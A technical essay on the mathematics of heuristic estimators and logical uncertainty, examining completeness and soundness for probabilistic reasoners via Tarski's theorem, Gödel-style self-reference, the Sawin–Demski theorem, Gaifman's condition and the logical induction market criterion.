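The argument proves only that a weakly complete estimator must let its estimate for G swing forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues have no grounds for ruling this out. In the same appendix, they expect some other self-referential sentences to make estimates oscillate indefinitely. They also give an example of meaningless soundness, an estimator that defers to the longest argument it has received. With that estimator, anyone can return the estimate for either G or "not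 G" to 1 by presenting a longer argument, so line 4 is false.

They themselves, however, expect a good estimator to give G an upper limit of 1 − ε, where ε is the probability it assigns, in the limit, to its own unsoundness. They presumably connect the two because, if the estimate for G settles, G can be false only if the estimate settles at 1, and an estimator that settles at 1 on a false sentence is unsound. An estimator that behaves as they expect is not weakly complete, by line 2. But this is a view of how a good estimator should treat G, and it doesn't rule out estimators that treat G differently.

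Nobody seems to have published a correction. Christiano and colleagues submitted the paper on 12 November 2022, and its public record lists no later version. Two later works from the same researchers are mainly about other properties, namely linearity and respect for proofs in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* and predictable errors in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. The gap barely affects the 2022 paper, which requires soundness but not completeness.

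### Where the step is valid

The last line would be correct if each sentence had one fixed probability, because the upper and lower limits would then be equal. Christiano had used almost the same sentence in that setting nine years earlier, in a paper with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, announced that paper in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

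*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* gives the following argument. Suppose P assigns probabilities coherently and can describe its own values exactly, meaning that P(φ) lies strictly between a and b if and only if P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 1". If P(G) is below 1, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence stating this, which is G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P(G) is below 1", so P(G) is below 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no such P exists.

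The 2013 paper keeps only one direction of the rule. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then P must assign probability 1 to the sentence stating this, but the converse may fail. The paper proves that some P satisfies this weaker rule. Any such P must still assign G a probability of exactly 1, since a lower value would lead to the same contradiction as before. "P(G) is below 1" is then false, so "not G" is a true sentence with probability 0, as in line 4 of the later argument. The later argument may have taken its last line from this setting, where estimates cannot fluctuate.

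The earlier draft also made a mistake, applying a rule about the sentences of one language to a G that might lie outside that language. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* pointed this out, and was thanked and promised a corrected version. The 2022 argument doesn't have this problem because a heuristic estimator is a program, so its G is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic and completeness applies to it.

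### Strong completeness is impossible

Changing "upper" to "lower" in line 4 gives a valid proof that strong completeness is impossible. If the upper limit of G is 1, then the lower limit of "not G" is 0, by the rule for negation. But "not G" is true, so strong completeness requires its lower limit to be 1. Line 2 also applies to strong completeness, because a sentence whose upper limit is below 1 has a lower limit below 1. Christiano and colleagues mention strong completeness only in a parenthesis and don't give this proof.

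A second sentence, also absent from their paper, gives more information. Let G′ say "the lower limit of G′ is below 1". There are two cases:

- If the lower limit of G′ is 1, then G′ is false and "not G′" is true. The upper limit of "not G′" is 1 − 1 = 0, so the estimator violates both forms of completeness, and soundness as well.
- If the lower limit of G′ is below 1, then G′ is true, and the estimator violates strong completeness.

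A sound estimator must be in the second case. So for each sound estimator, G′ is a true sentence whose estimate no finite set of arguments can hold arbitrarily close to 1. If we treat the proof checker as an estimator and its axioms are consistent, a sentence has a lower limit of 1 exactly when it is provable. G′ then amounts to "G′ is not provable", Gödel's original example of an unprovable truth.

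Both proofs need the rule for negation. A program that returned 1 for every sentence would satisfy the definition of strong completeness, but its estimates for φ and "not φ" would sum to 2, which linearity forbids.

Asking for less than certainty doesn't help much. Suppose a specification requires only that, for every true sentence, some finite set of arguments keeps the estimate above 1/2 for good, whatever arguments are added later. Let H be the sentence "no finite set of arguments keeps the estimate for H above 1/2 for good". If H is true, the estimator fails the requirement on H. If H is false, then "not H" is true, and some finite set of arguments A keeps the estimate for H above 1/2 for good, and so keeps the estimate for "not H" below 1/2. Since someone can always add A, no set of arguments can keep the estimate for "not H" above 1/2 for good, and the estimator fails the requirement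 on "not H".

A lower limit of at least 1/2 for every truth is possible. The proof checker, which returns 1/2 whenever it has no proof or refutation, achieves this if its axioms are true. Its estimates then settle at 1 for provable truths and at 1/2 for unprovable ones. No estimator can guarantee a lower limit above 1/2 for all truths, so no program can do better than the proof checker on this measure.

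### A proof from Tarski's theorem

Strong completeness is also impossible because arithmetic cannot define its own truth, as Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s. No formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic holds for exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. If one did, we could use self-reference to construct a sentence that means "True does not hold for this sentence's code number". That sentence would be true if and only if it was not true, as in the liar paradox.

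A strongly complete estimator would supply the formula that Tarski ruled out. If φ is true, its lower limit is 1, so some finite set of arguments keeps its estimate above 1/2 for good. If φ is false, then "not φ" has a lower limit of 1. Some set of arguments therefore keeps the estimate for φ close to 0, and no other set can keep it above 1/2. So φ is true exactly when

there is a finite set A such that Ẽ(φ, B) > 1/2 for every finite set B that contains A.

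This condition is a formula of arithmetic for the same reason as before, which contradicts Tarski's theorem. No strongly complete estimator exists.

Christiano and colleagues don't give this proof. It isn't independent of the previous one, since replacing True with the condition above turns the liar's sentence into H. But it shows that the result assumes only the rule for negation and that arithmetic can describe the estimator. The estimator may run for any length of time. It may even consult an imaginary device that reveals which programs eventually halt, because arithmetic can describe that device too. A faster computer or a better algorithm therefore can't avoid the result.

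Tarski's theorem also implies that no estimator can be both weakly complete and strongly sound. The condition "the upper limit of φ is 1" is a formula of arithmetic. In a weakly complete estimator it holds for every truth, so by Tarski's theorem it must also hold for at least one falsehood. G is an example, because a weakly complete estimator makes G false and gives it an upper limit of 1. Strong soundness rules this out by requiring every false sentence to have an upper limit below 1.

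Probabilities do not offer a way round this proof, although MIRI called the 2013 result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. An example from *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows why. Consider the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." A probability assignment of the 2013 kind gives it exactly 30%. The assignment also gives probability 1 to claims that locate this value as closely as desired, short of exactly, such as the claims that it is above 0.2999 and below 0.30001. Since 30% is not less than 30%, the statement is false, and its negation is a true sentence whose probability stays at 70%. The assignment avoids the paradox by leaving some truths uncertain, so it is not complete. The 2013 proof also gives no method for computing the assignment.

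### A worthless reasoner that is weakly complete

No other argument can fill the gap in the argument against weak completeness, because weakly complete estimators exist. One example is the estimator that defers to the longest argument. A critic could reject it for ignoring proofs, but the following version, which is not in the paper, takes proofs into account and is still worthless.

Call a sentence basic if it is not built from other sentences with "and", "or" and "not". The twin prime conjecture is basic, and so is "1 + 1 = 2". The program accepts two kinds of argument:

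- A proof from the usual axioms of arithmetic, which we assume are true.
- A list of finitely many basic sentences, followed by any amount of filler. The list declares these sentences true and all other basic sentences false. The usual rules for "and", "or" and "not" then give every other sentence a truth value.

The program discards every list that makes a proved sentence false. For instance, once someone supplies a proof of "1 + 1 = 2", it discards every list that omits this sentence. Among the remaining lists it picks the longest, counting the filler and breaking ties alphabetically. Its estimate for φ is 1 if this list makes φ true and 0 if it makes φ false. If no list remains, the program searches all possible lists in a fixed order until it finds one that makes every proved sentence true. The search may be slow, but it always ends, because a list of the basic truths that occur in the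 proved sentences would make them all true.

Let φ be any true sentence, and let the doubter present any finite set of arguments. The defender replies with a list of all the true basic sentences that occur in φ or in the sentences that the doubter has proved. This list makes φ true and, because the axioms are true, agrees with the proofs. The defender adds enough filler to make the list the longest, which raises the estimate to 1. Since this works against anything the doubter presents, the upper limit of φ is 1, so the program is weakly complete.

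The defender needs no evidence for φ. If the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, there are always lists that agree with the proofs so far, some making φ true and others making it false. Whoever adds more filler determines the estimate. The estimate settles only for sentences that the axioms prove or refute, so the program is no more informative than a proof checker.

G is one of the sentences whose probability swings. Because the program is weakly complete, G is false and its probability has an upper limit of 1. "Not G" is true, and its probability also has an upper limit of 1. Line 4 of the original argument would make that second limit 0, so "not G" is a counterexample to line 4.

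For quantities built by adding and multiplying the truth values of finitely many sentences, such a program has five of the six properties on Christiano and colleagues' list. The estimate of a constant is that constant. Estimates are linear, because they all come from a single list. Proofs constrain every later estimate, and the order and repetition of arguments make no difference. The presumption of independence also holds, because the truth value of "φ and ψ" on any list is the product of the values of φ and ψ. The program fails only the informal requirement that irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate, because a longer list can reverse an estimate without containing any reason for the change.

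### A more respectable example

Less contrived reasoners can also be weakly complete in this empty way. One example starts by treating all basic sentences as independent fair coins, then conditions on the theorems it receives. This reasoner obeys the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not" and never gives probability 0 to a sentence that the axioms don't refute. It therefore meets the conditions of the theorem in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, so well-chosen theorems can push its probability for an undecided sentence arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

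The property that the essay presents as a defect also makes the reasoner weakly complete. If a true sentence is provable, the defender presents a proof. If it isn't, the defender can present theorems that drive its probability towards 1, whatever the doubter has presented before, though the doubter can do the same for the sentence's negation.

According to the essay, the same manipulation also works on sentences whose proofs exist but have not yet reached the reasoner. Until they do, the reasoner can be almost certain of something that will turn out to be false. The problem therefore matters even to someone who does not care about sentences that will never be proved or refuted.

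Sam Eisenstat's reasoner, from *An Untrollable Mathematician*, resists this manipulation by keeping the probability of each undecided sentence under a fixed ceiling below 1. The probability of a truth that is never proved therefore has an upper limit below 1, so the reasoner is not weakly complete. Requiring weak completeness would exclude this reasoner, whose probabilities settle, but allow the one that anyone can push in either direction.

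Weak completeness therefore doesn't count in a reasoner's favour until we know what probabilities it gives false sentences. One useful check is to ask which sentences φ have an upper limit of 1 for both φ and "not φ". A weakly complete reasoner must have at least one such sentence. Otherwise every false sentence would have an upper limit below 1, making the reasoner strongly sound as well as weakly complete, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

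## Where completeness can be had, and what it costs

No program can be strongly complete for all of arithmetic, but a specification could require completeness on a smaller class of sentences, such as the theorems or the universal sentences. The tradeoffs depend on the class and on the specification's other requirements. In the simplest setting, a program can compute the reasoner's probabilities for each day.

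### Theorems

Completeness for theorems is easy to achieve. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes a method that starts every sentence at probability 0, lists all possible proofs in order, and raises each sentence to 1 when its proof appears. Every theorem eventually reaches 1, and every other sentence stays at 0.

This reasoner is complete for theorems but unsound, because it leaves every truth that the axioms cannot prove at 0. A simple fix is to start sentences at 1/2 instead and lower them to 0 when they are refuted. The reasoner then behaves like the proof checker, which is sound when its axioms are true.

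Neither version gives any information about a theorem until its proof is found, which is too late to be useful when the shortest proof is astronomically long. Raising the probability earlier, as logical induction aims to do, is the hard part, and completeness for theorems doesn't require it.

The theorems include every true sentence of the form "this program halts", because a record of the program running until it stops is a proof, but they omit some true sentences of the form "this program never halts".

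### Universal sentences

"This program never halts" is a universal sentence because it means that the program is still running after every number of steps. A reasoner can give it probability 1, run the program, and lower the probability to 0 if the program halts. The same method works for any universal sentence if the reasoner searches for counterexamples instead of running a program. The search eventually finds a counterexample to any false sentence, so its probability falls to 0, while true sentences stay at 1 forever. The reasoner is therefore strongly complete for universal sentences and their negations.

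This reasoner changes the probability of each sentence at most once, but while the probability is 1, nobody can tell whether it will change later. It assigns Goldbach's conjecture probability 1 today, and would have done so before anyone had checked any even numbers. A more cautious version could assign the conjecture probability 1 − 1/(n + 2) after n successful checks, and its probabilities would converge to the same limit.

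This policy reverses the crude default that Christiano and colleagues mention, under which almost every universal sentence starts with probability 0. It also requires no mathematical insight, so completeness for universal sentences is weak evidence of good reasoning unless the reasoner must also meet other requirements.

### Π2 sentences and trial and error

"This program halts on every input" is a Π2 sentence. In separate 1965 papers, E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam worked out which questions a program can settle by trial and error. The program makes a guess each day and may change it any finite number of times. It never has to signal that it has finished, but its final guess must be right.

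They found that a program can settle a question in this way exactly when the answers "yes" and "no" can both be put in the form "there is a number a such that, for every number b, a mechanically checkable relation holds between a and b". Questions about universal sentences meet this condition, but the question of whether a program halts on every input does not, as can be shown by considering a program that predicts its own behaviour.

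Let R be a program that takes a number k as input. It computes the reasoner's probabilities for the sentence "R halts on every input", one day after another, and halts once it has found k days on which the probability was below 1/2. R can refer to itself by the same method as the sentence G in the argument about completeness. There are two cases:

- If R halts on every input, the probability was below 1/2 on infinitely many days. The sentence is true, but its probability does not settle at 1.
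- If R fails to halt on some input k, the probability was below 1/2 on fewer than k days. The sentence is false, but its probability does not settle at 0.

This works against any computable reasoner, so no computable sequence of probabilities settles on the truth for every Π2 sentence.

Letting people choose the arguments doesn't help. Suppose a heuristic estimator were strongly complete for Π2 sentences and their negations. Someone could list all possible arguments in a fixed order and give the estimator the first n on day n. For a true sentence φ, some finite set of arguments keeps the estimate above 0.99 whatever arguments are added later, and the list eventually includes that set. The same holds for every level below 1, so the daily estimates would converge to 1 for true sentences and, by the rule for negation, to 0 for false ones, which R rules out.

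Unlike the proof from Tarski's theorem, this argument applies only to ordinary programs. A reasoner with an imaginary device that reveals which programs halt could treat Π2 sentences as an ordinary program treats universal ones, by starting each at probability 1 and looking for an input on which the corresponding program fails to halt. The obstacle would then arise at the next class of sentences.

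Weak completeness is still possible for Π2 sentences, and here it is informative. Suppose a reasoner searches for ever larger twin primes, and gives the twin prime conjecture probability 1 on days when it finds a new pair and 0 on all other days. If there are infinitely many pairs, the probability returns to 1 infinitely often, so its upper limit is 1; if there are finitely many, the probability eventually stays at 0, and so the upper limit is 0. The upper limit therefore matches the conjecture's truth value, but nobody can determine it on any particular day, and the day's probability is useless as a forecast.

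Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, make a related complaint about all probabilities that a program can only approach in the limit. At no finite stage does anyone know how close the current value is to its limit, or whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on limits, but their large-sample methods come with rates of convergence. Mercier and colleagues therefore consider limit-computable probabilities useless in practice. For the reasoner that starts universal sentences at 1, this objection applies to probabilities of 1 but not to probabilities of 0, which that reasoner never has to take back.

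### Gaifman's condition

The methods so far treat each sentence separately, whereas a coherent reasoner has to make its probabilities fit together. Coherence alone doesn't make it confident of true universal sentences, because the axioms of arithmetic also hold in structures with extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. A property can hold for every whole number and fail for one of these extra elements, so a coherent reasoner may be certain of each instance of a universal sentence and still doubt the sentence itself.

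In 1964 Haim Gaifman introduced a condition that removes this doubt. For any property ψ,

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

If 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only numbers, a claim about every number is true whenever all its instances are, so its probability should not be lower than their joint probability. When a universal sentence is true, a calculation proves each instance. A coherent reasoner therefore gives every finite group of instances probability 1, and under Gaifman's condition it also gives the universal sentence probability 1.

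The full condition, which applies to sentences of every class, is too strong for any program. Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent assignment that gives the usual axioms of arithmetic probability 1 and satisfies the condition must give every truth probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. Their proof works up through the classes one at a time. If the twin prime conjecture is true, for example, each instance ("there is a twin prime pair above 1,000") is provable and has probability 1, so the conjecture does too. If it is false, then for some number n the universal sentence "there is no twin prime pair above n" is true and has probability 1, so the conjecture has probability 0. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so no program can approach it even in the limit.

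Garrabrant and colleagues list a milder version of completeness, limited to universal sentences, among the properties people have wanted from a reasoner. It requires the reasoner's probability for a true universal sentence to approach 1 as the reasoner sees more and more of the sentence's instances, with every instance eventually included.

### The Sawin–Demski theorem

Even the milder version has a drawback, shown by a theorem from a July 2013 workshop that Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up as *Computable probability distributions which converge on believing true Π1 sentences will disbelieve true Π2 sentences*. According to the abstract, given in MIRI's *New report* (2014), if a reasoner's probabilities for true universal (Π1) sentences approach 1, and it has some plausible coherence properties, then it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

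For example, let Z be the sentence "for every k above 0, there is a day after day k on which the probability of Z is below 1/k". Z is true exactly when the lower limit of its probability over time is 0. Running the reasoner gives the probability of Z on any given day, so Z is a Π2 sentence.

1. Suppose Z is false. Then for some k, the probability of Z is at least 1/k on every day after day k.
2. Let U be the sentence that states this for that particular k. U is a true universal sentence, so its probability approaches 1.
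3. U and Z contradict each other, and a short proof shows it. In the limit, a coherent reasoner's probabilities for U and Z can sum to at most 1, so the probability of Z approaches 0. But U says that it stays at or above 1/k, which is a contradiction.
4. Therefore Z is true, and its lower limit is 0. If its probability converges at all, it converges to 0.

Z is then true, but its probability falls to 0 and stays there. The reasoner is complete for universal sentences but unsound for Π2 sentences, which are one class higher.

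The argument needs only a weak form of coherence, in which the probabilities of two provably incompatible sentences sum to at most 1 in the limit. Its reach is also limited, because Z is a statement about the reasoner itself. Nothing in the proof suggests the reasoner would give probability 0 to the twin prime conjecture.

The same proof works for heuristic estimators, with sets of arguments in place of days. If an estimator is linear, respects proofs and is strongly complete for universal sentences, then its own version of Z is a true sentence whose estimate has a lower limit of 0, which violates strong soundness. The estimator could still satisfy ordinary soundness, because the estimate for Z need not converge. Good arguments might always be able to raise it again, as long as other arguments could always lower it. This is another reason to define soundness with the upper limit.

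### Full coherence makes it impossible

According to Garrabrant and colleagues, no program can compute probabilities for each day that converge to a coherent assignment and also converge to 1 on every true universal sentence. Adding more coherence therefore does not solve the reasoner's problem. This conflict arises even without considering Π2 truths.

One way to prove this is to turn probabilities into guesses. The guess for each sentence starts as "no", changes to "yes" when the probability rises above 0.6, and changes back to "no" when it falls below 0.4. A probability that converges can cross the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 only finitely many times, so every guess eventually settles.

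Let W be the sentence "from some day on, the guess about W is always 'no'". There are two ways the guess could settle:

- If it settles on "no", then for some day k, "the guess about W is 'no' on every day from k on" is a true universal sentence, so its probability approaches 1. It implies W, so the probability of W also approaches 1. The guess must then change to "yes".
- If it settles on "yes", then a true universal sentence says so, and its probability approaches 1. It contradicts W, so the probability of W approaches 0. The guess must then change to "no".

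Both cases are impossible, so no reasoner meets all three requirements. A reasoner can be in the position Sawin and Demski describe only if it is not fully coherent or some of its probabilities never settle. A crude reasoner of the first kind gives every universal sentence probability 1 until it finds a counterexample, and gives every other sentence probability 0. It never gives high probabilities to two incompatible sentences for long, but it gives 0 to both the twin prime conjecture and its negation.

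### Never certain that arithmetic is consistent

Non-dogmatism is the requirement never to give probability 0 to a sentence that nobody has disproved. Its conflict with completeness for universal sentences is even simpler. Any reasoner that is non-dogmatic in the limit, such as logical induction, must leave some probability for the negation of every unprovable truth, so its limiting probability for that truth is below 1.

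If the axioms of arithmetic are consistent, the sentence expressing their consistency is one of these unprovable truths. It is a universal sentence because it states that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. A non-dogmatic reasoner can therefore never become certain that arithmetic is consistent, no matter how many proofs it examines without finding a contradiction.

The requirement applies in the limit, so the probabilities may violate it on individual days. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if someone sets all of a logical inductor's probabilities to 0 on day 23, the inductor still satisfies their definition and later recovers.

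Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski for the result that a computable reasoner with a very weak form of coherence cannot satisfy both non-dogmatism and the milder version of Gaifman's condition. As they state the two requirements, the sentence about consistency is enough to make them conflict. The argument with Z also shows that if a reasoner gives up non-dogmatism and its probabilities converge, it must give probability 0 to a truth, and not only to falsehoods such as "the axioms are inconsistent".

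If a non-dogmatic reasoner's probabilities converge to a coherent assignment, they cannot end at even 0.999 for every true universal sentence. The proof with W still works if every true universal sentence ends at 2/3 or more, because W would then end either at 2/3 or more or at 1/3 or less, outside the gap between 0.4 and 0.6.

Conditional probabilities extend the result to every positive level. Suppose the limiting probabilities of all true universal sentences were at or above some positive number, and let m be the largest such number. Some true universal sentence θ must then have a limiting probability below 1.5m. For any true universal sentence φ, "θ and φ" is equivalent to another true universal sentence, so its limiting probability is at least m. The limiting probability of φ given θ is therefore above m/(1.5m) = 2/3. The reasoner's probabilities conditional on θ would be computable,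 converge to a coherent assignment, and give every true universal sentence a limiting probability above 2/3, which the previous argument rules out.

Every such reasoner therefore gives some true universal sentences limiting probabilities below one in a million, and the same holds for any other positive threshold. A non-dogmatic reasoner keeps each of these probabilities above 0, and so remains sound if its axioms are true, but no single positive lower bound holds for all of them. The proof constructs the low-probability sentences from claims about the reasoner's own guesses, and gives no reason to expect a low probability for Goldbach's conjecture.

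### Which combinations are possible

If the probabilities need not be computable, Gaifman's condition is compatible with a weak form of non-dogmatism. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) show that it conflicts with the strong form, which gives positive probability to every sentence that holds in at least one structure. "The axioms are inconsistent" is such a sentence, because it holds in some of the structures with extra elements. They also construct assignments that satisfy both Gaifman's condition and the weak form of non-dogmatism, and these can learn universal sentences in the limit. Citing Sawin and Demski, Garrabrant and colleagues report that no program can approximate the proposed assignment.

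Without Gaifman's condition, a program can approach a coherent assignment. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes the goal as an algorithm that outputs a sequence of probabilities for each sentence, with coherent limits. Mercier and colleagues give a simple construction that goes through all sentences in a fixed order and accepts each one unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. A program can approximate this by trial and error, treating a sentence as unrefuted until it finds a refutation. Mercier and colleagues also prove that no program can compute a coherent assignment directly, so a program can at best approach one in the limit.

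This assignment is coherent but unsound. A formula of arithmetic can define the list of accepted sentences, so by Tarski's theorem the list differs from the list of truths, and some true sentence has probability 0. Mercier and colleagues take a weighted average of several such lists to obtain probabilities between 0 and 1. Averaging finitely many lists does not restore soundness. Each list omits some truth, and joining these truths with "and" gives a true sentence that every list omits, so its average probability is still 0. Coherence therefore does not guarantee soundness, which has to be a separate requirement.

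Logical induction combines computable probabilities, coherent limits and non-dogmatism, but gives up completeness for universal sentences. Sam Eisenstat's reasoner makes a similar trade and also resists being misled by selected proofs. Demski had feared that this resistance would conflict with ordinary Bayesian updating. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, he argued that a reasoner that used Bayesian updates would be easier to mislead, while one that updated in some other way would have an incentive to change its own design. He left open whether a reasoner could avoid both problems.

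According to *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Eisenstat's reasoner responds to proofs by Bayesian updating, and its probabilities converge to a coherent distribution. The fixed ceiling on the probabilities it gives unproved truths also applies to the consistency of arithmetic, so the designer who chooses its starting distribution decides in advance how confident it can become that arithmetic is consistent.

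## How to tell a meaningful soundness claim from an empty one

Each sound reasoner so far is sound because of a rule in its design, not because of anything it learned about particular sentences. The proof checker, for example, assigns probability 1/2 to every unsettled sentence, and Eisenstat's reasoner keeps the probability of each one within a fixed range. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of soundness trivial and list four ways for an estimator to get it. Each way can be recognised by its effects.

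### Never giving zero without a disproof

The first way is non-dogmatism, which the previous section described. If the axioms are true, nobody can disprove a true sentence, so its estimate never reaches 0.

Christiano and colleagues treat non-dogmatism as enough for soundness, but the definition requires slightly more. Suppose an estimator starts φ at 1/2 and halves the estimate each time it receives a failed attempt at a proof. It never outputs 0, but a doubter can keep submitting failed attempts, and if nothing raises the estimate again, the upper limit of φ is 0. If φ is true but unprovable, this estimator is non-dogmatic but unsound. A specification should therefore require a floor for each undisproved sentence, meaning a positive level to which arguments can always return the estimate.

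A soundness claim is empty if its proof works equally well for false sentences. "The axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent" is presumably false, but it cannot be refuted from the axioms, so an estimator with floors keeps its probability above 0 forever. False universal sentences don't work for this test because a counterexample disproves each one.

### Deferring to whoever speaks last

An estimator that sides with the last speaker is sound because a defender can always reply. The estimator from earlier sections, which defers to the longest argument, is sound in the same way. If a doubter submits ten pages against Goldbach's conjecture, the defender can submit eleven in favour.

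If adding filler to an argument changes the estimate, the soundness claim is empty. Swinging estimates alone don't show that an estimator is at fault. The estimates for the infinite series also swung, but in that case each side had to present correct values of new terms.

Another of Christiano and colleagues' goals rules this estimator out. Take an informal argument that some quantity X is about μ, such as the estimate for twin primes, where mathematicians would be very surprised by a large revision. The estimator should accept a formal version π of the argument, in the sense that

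there is a π such that Ẽ(X, B) ≈ μ for every finite set B that contains π.

How close the estimate must stay to μ depends on the problem. For the chance that SHA-256 outputs all zeros on some input, arguments that shift the estimate by about 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but finding one that shifts it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis. A designer could meet this goal for any fixed list of examples by writing the answers into the program, so Christiano and colleagues propose judging estimators on examples the designer has not seen. An estimator that defers to the longest argument fails on every example, because someone can always add a longer argument.

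### Counting confirmed instances

Suppose an estimator gives any universal sentence a probability of 50% once someone has verified its first 10¹⁰⁰ instances, unless someone finds a counterexample. If the sentence is true, a finite argument verifying those instances exists, though it would be impractical to write down. The defender can therefore bring every true universal sentence back to 50% without anyone learning why it is true.

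A rule can learn from instances without becoming confident in the universal sentence. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, says that after n successes in a row, the next case succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying these probabilities gives (n + 1)/(n + N + 1) for the chance that the next N cases all succeed. After a million successes, the rule gives the next case a probability of almost 1, but the probability that the next million cases all succeed is only about 1/2, and the probability that all the remaining cases succeed is 0. A reasoner can therefore predict instances very well and still be unsound, unless the instances also raise the probability it assigns to the universal sentence itself.

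The test is to compare the estimator's probability for an unexamined instance before and after it is given a thousand confirmed instances. A deductive estimator changes this probability only if some argument connects the unexamined instance to the confirmed ones. The probability of the universal sentence is a poor guide, because even a deductive estimator may raise it as instances are confirmed and fewer chances of failure remain.

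Christiano and colleagues consider soundness interesting only for deductive estimators, largely because of this route. They add that an estimator cannot easily accept such evidence while keeping the six properties on their list.

### Holding out for a reason nobody has found

Suppose an estimator has been given the argument from independence for infinitely many twin primes. It assigns a 1% chance that the primes have some structure nobody has noticed and, if they do, a 50% chance that this structure makes the number of twin primes finite. It therefore still assigns 0.5% to "There are only finitely many twin primes". If it reserves some probability in this way for every sentence, it is sound.

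Christiano and colleagues think a reasonable estimator could allow for arguments about undiscovered structure, but they question whether the hope for such arguments is justified. If twin primes do run out, there may be a concrete reason that someone could have presented. Alternatively, the estimator may have avoided a mistake only by indefinitely allowing for an argument that doesn't exist.

If the reserve falls towards 0 as searches for structure fail, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on, it cannot guarantee a positive upper limit. If it stops falling at some positive level, that level is a floor like a non-dogmatic estimator's. In both cases, the informative test is whether the estimator would remain sound with the reserve set to zero.

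### Designs with a built-in floor

Non-dogmatism is a design goal in much of the earlier literature. Hutter and colleagues derive it from the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is zero or close to it. This implies that possible events need positive probability. Applied to sentences, it gives the strong form of non-dogmatism, which conflicts with Gaifman's condition, as explained in the previous section.

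A standard construction assigns probabilities to structures first, then uses them to assign probabilities to sentences. A simple version numbers all the sentences that the axioms do not refute. For each k, it picks one structure in which the k-th sentence holds and gives that structure weight 2⁻ᵏ. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the structures in which it holds. The resulting probabilities are coherent, and the fortieth sentence gets at least 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. That lower bound depends only on the sentence's place in the list, not on whether the sentence is true or important.

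No program can carry out this recipe exactly, because no program can list the sentences that the axioms do not refute. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Abram Demski with an earlier computable algorithm, published in 2012, whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. They also credit him with the first formal statement of a stronger requirement, uniform non-dogmatism, which applies to infinite lists of axioms that a program can write out, such as those of set theory. If a reasoner gave each axiom a positive probability, say 1/2, and treated the axioms as independent, the probability that the first n are all true would fall towards 0 as n grows. Uniform non-dogmatism requires that probability to stay above some fixed positive number for every n, provided the axioms are consistent. Logical induction also satisfies this requirement.

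In 2014 MIRI announced Paul Christiano's report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, which suggests a tractable algorithm for reasoners with limited computing power. The algorithm relaxes logical consistency requirements but is meant to keep useful inferences and correct updates on evidence. The report also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains physical observations, so observations can be evidence about mathematics. Christiano and colleagues later listed this algorithm with Demski's, logical induction and the work of Hutter and colleagues as designs for which non-dogmatism is a defining property.

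### The market criterion

Logical induction has no explicit floor. Its non-dogmatism follows from a condition on market prices, which Garrabrant and colleagues build up as follows:

1. Each day, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence. As before, a share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise.
2. A deductive process releases finitely many theorems each day. An assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences is plausible on a given day if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem released so far true.
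3. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at the posted prices. It can spend more time on its decision as the days pass, but only at a polynomial rate. Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in an order.
4. On each day, every plausible assignment gives a value to the trader's cash and shares.
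5. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper bound.
6. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader of this kind exploits them.

A trader can gain under these rules from a sentence that nobody ever proves. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is provable. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the theorem appears, every plausible assignment makes at least one of the sentences true, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat this forever.

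The continuity condition deals with self-reference. A sentence can be defined to be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would profit at every price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm uses this fact every day to search for prices at which a growing collection of traders, each with a limited budget, together gain at most a tiny amount.

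### Why an unrefuted sentence keeps a positive price

Suppose the axioms do not refute φ but its price falls to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that would exploit this. It starts with $1, buys one share for at most 50 cents when the price drops below 1/2, another for at most 25 cents when the price drops below 1/4, and so on. (To meet the continuity condition, the actual trader buys each share in fractions as the price falls.)

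After 20 purchases the trader has spent less than $1 and owns 20 shares. Since the axioms do not refute φ, some plausible assignment makes φ true, and under that assignment the trader is at least $19 ahead. If the price keeps falling toward 0, the possible gain grows without limit, and the trader can never lose more than $1. The criterion rules this out, so the price cannot fall to 0.

This argument works even if φ is false and nobody ever proves φ or pays the trader. The gain is hypothetical, and it exists because no theorem has ruled out the truth assignments in which φ is true. Logical induction is therefore sound for the same reason as any other non-dogmatic reasoner, although the argument is much less obvious.

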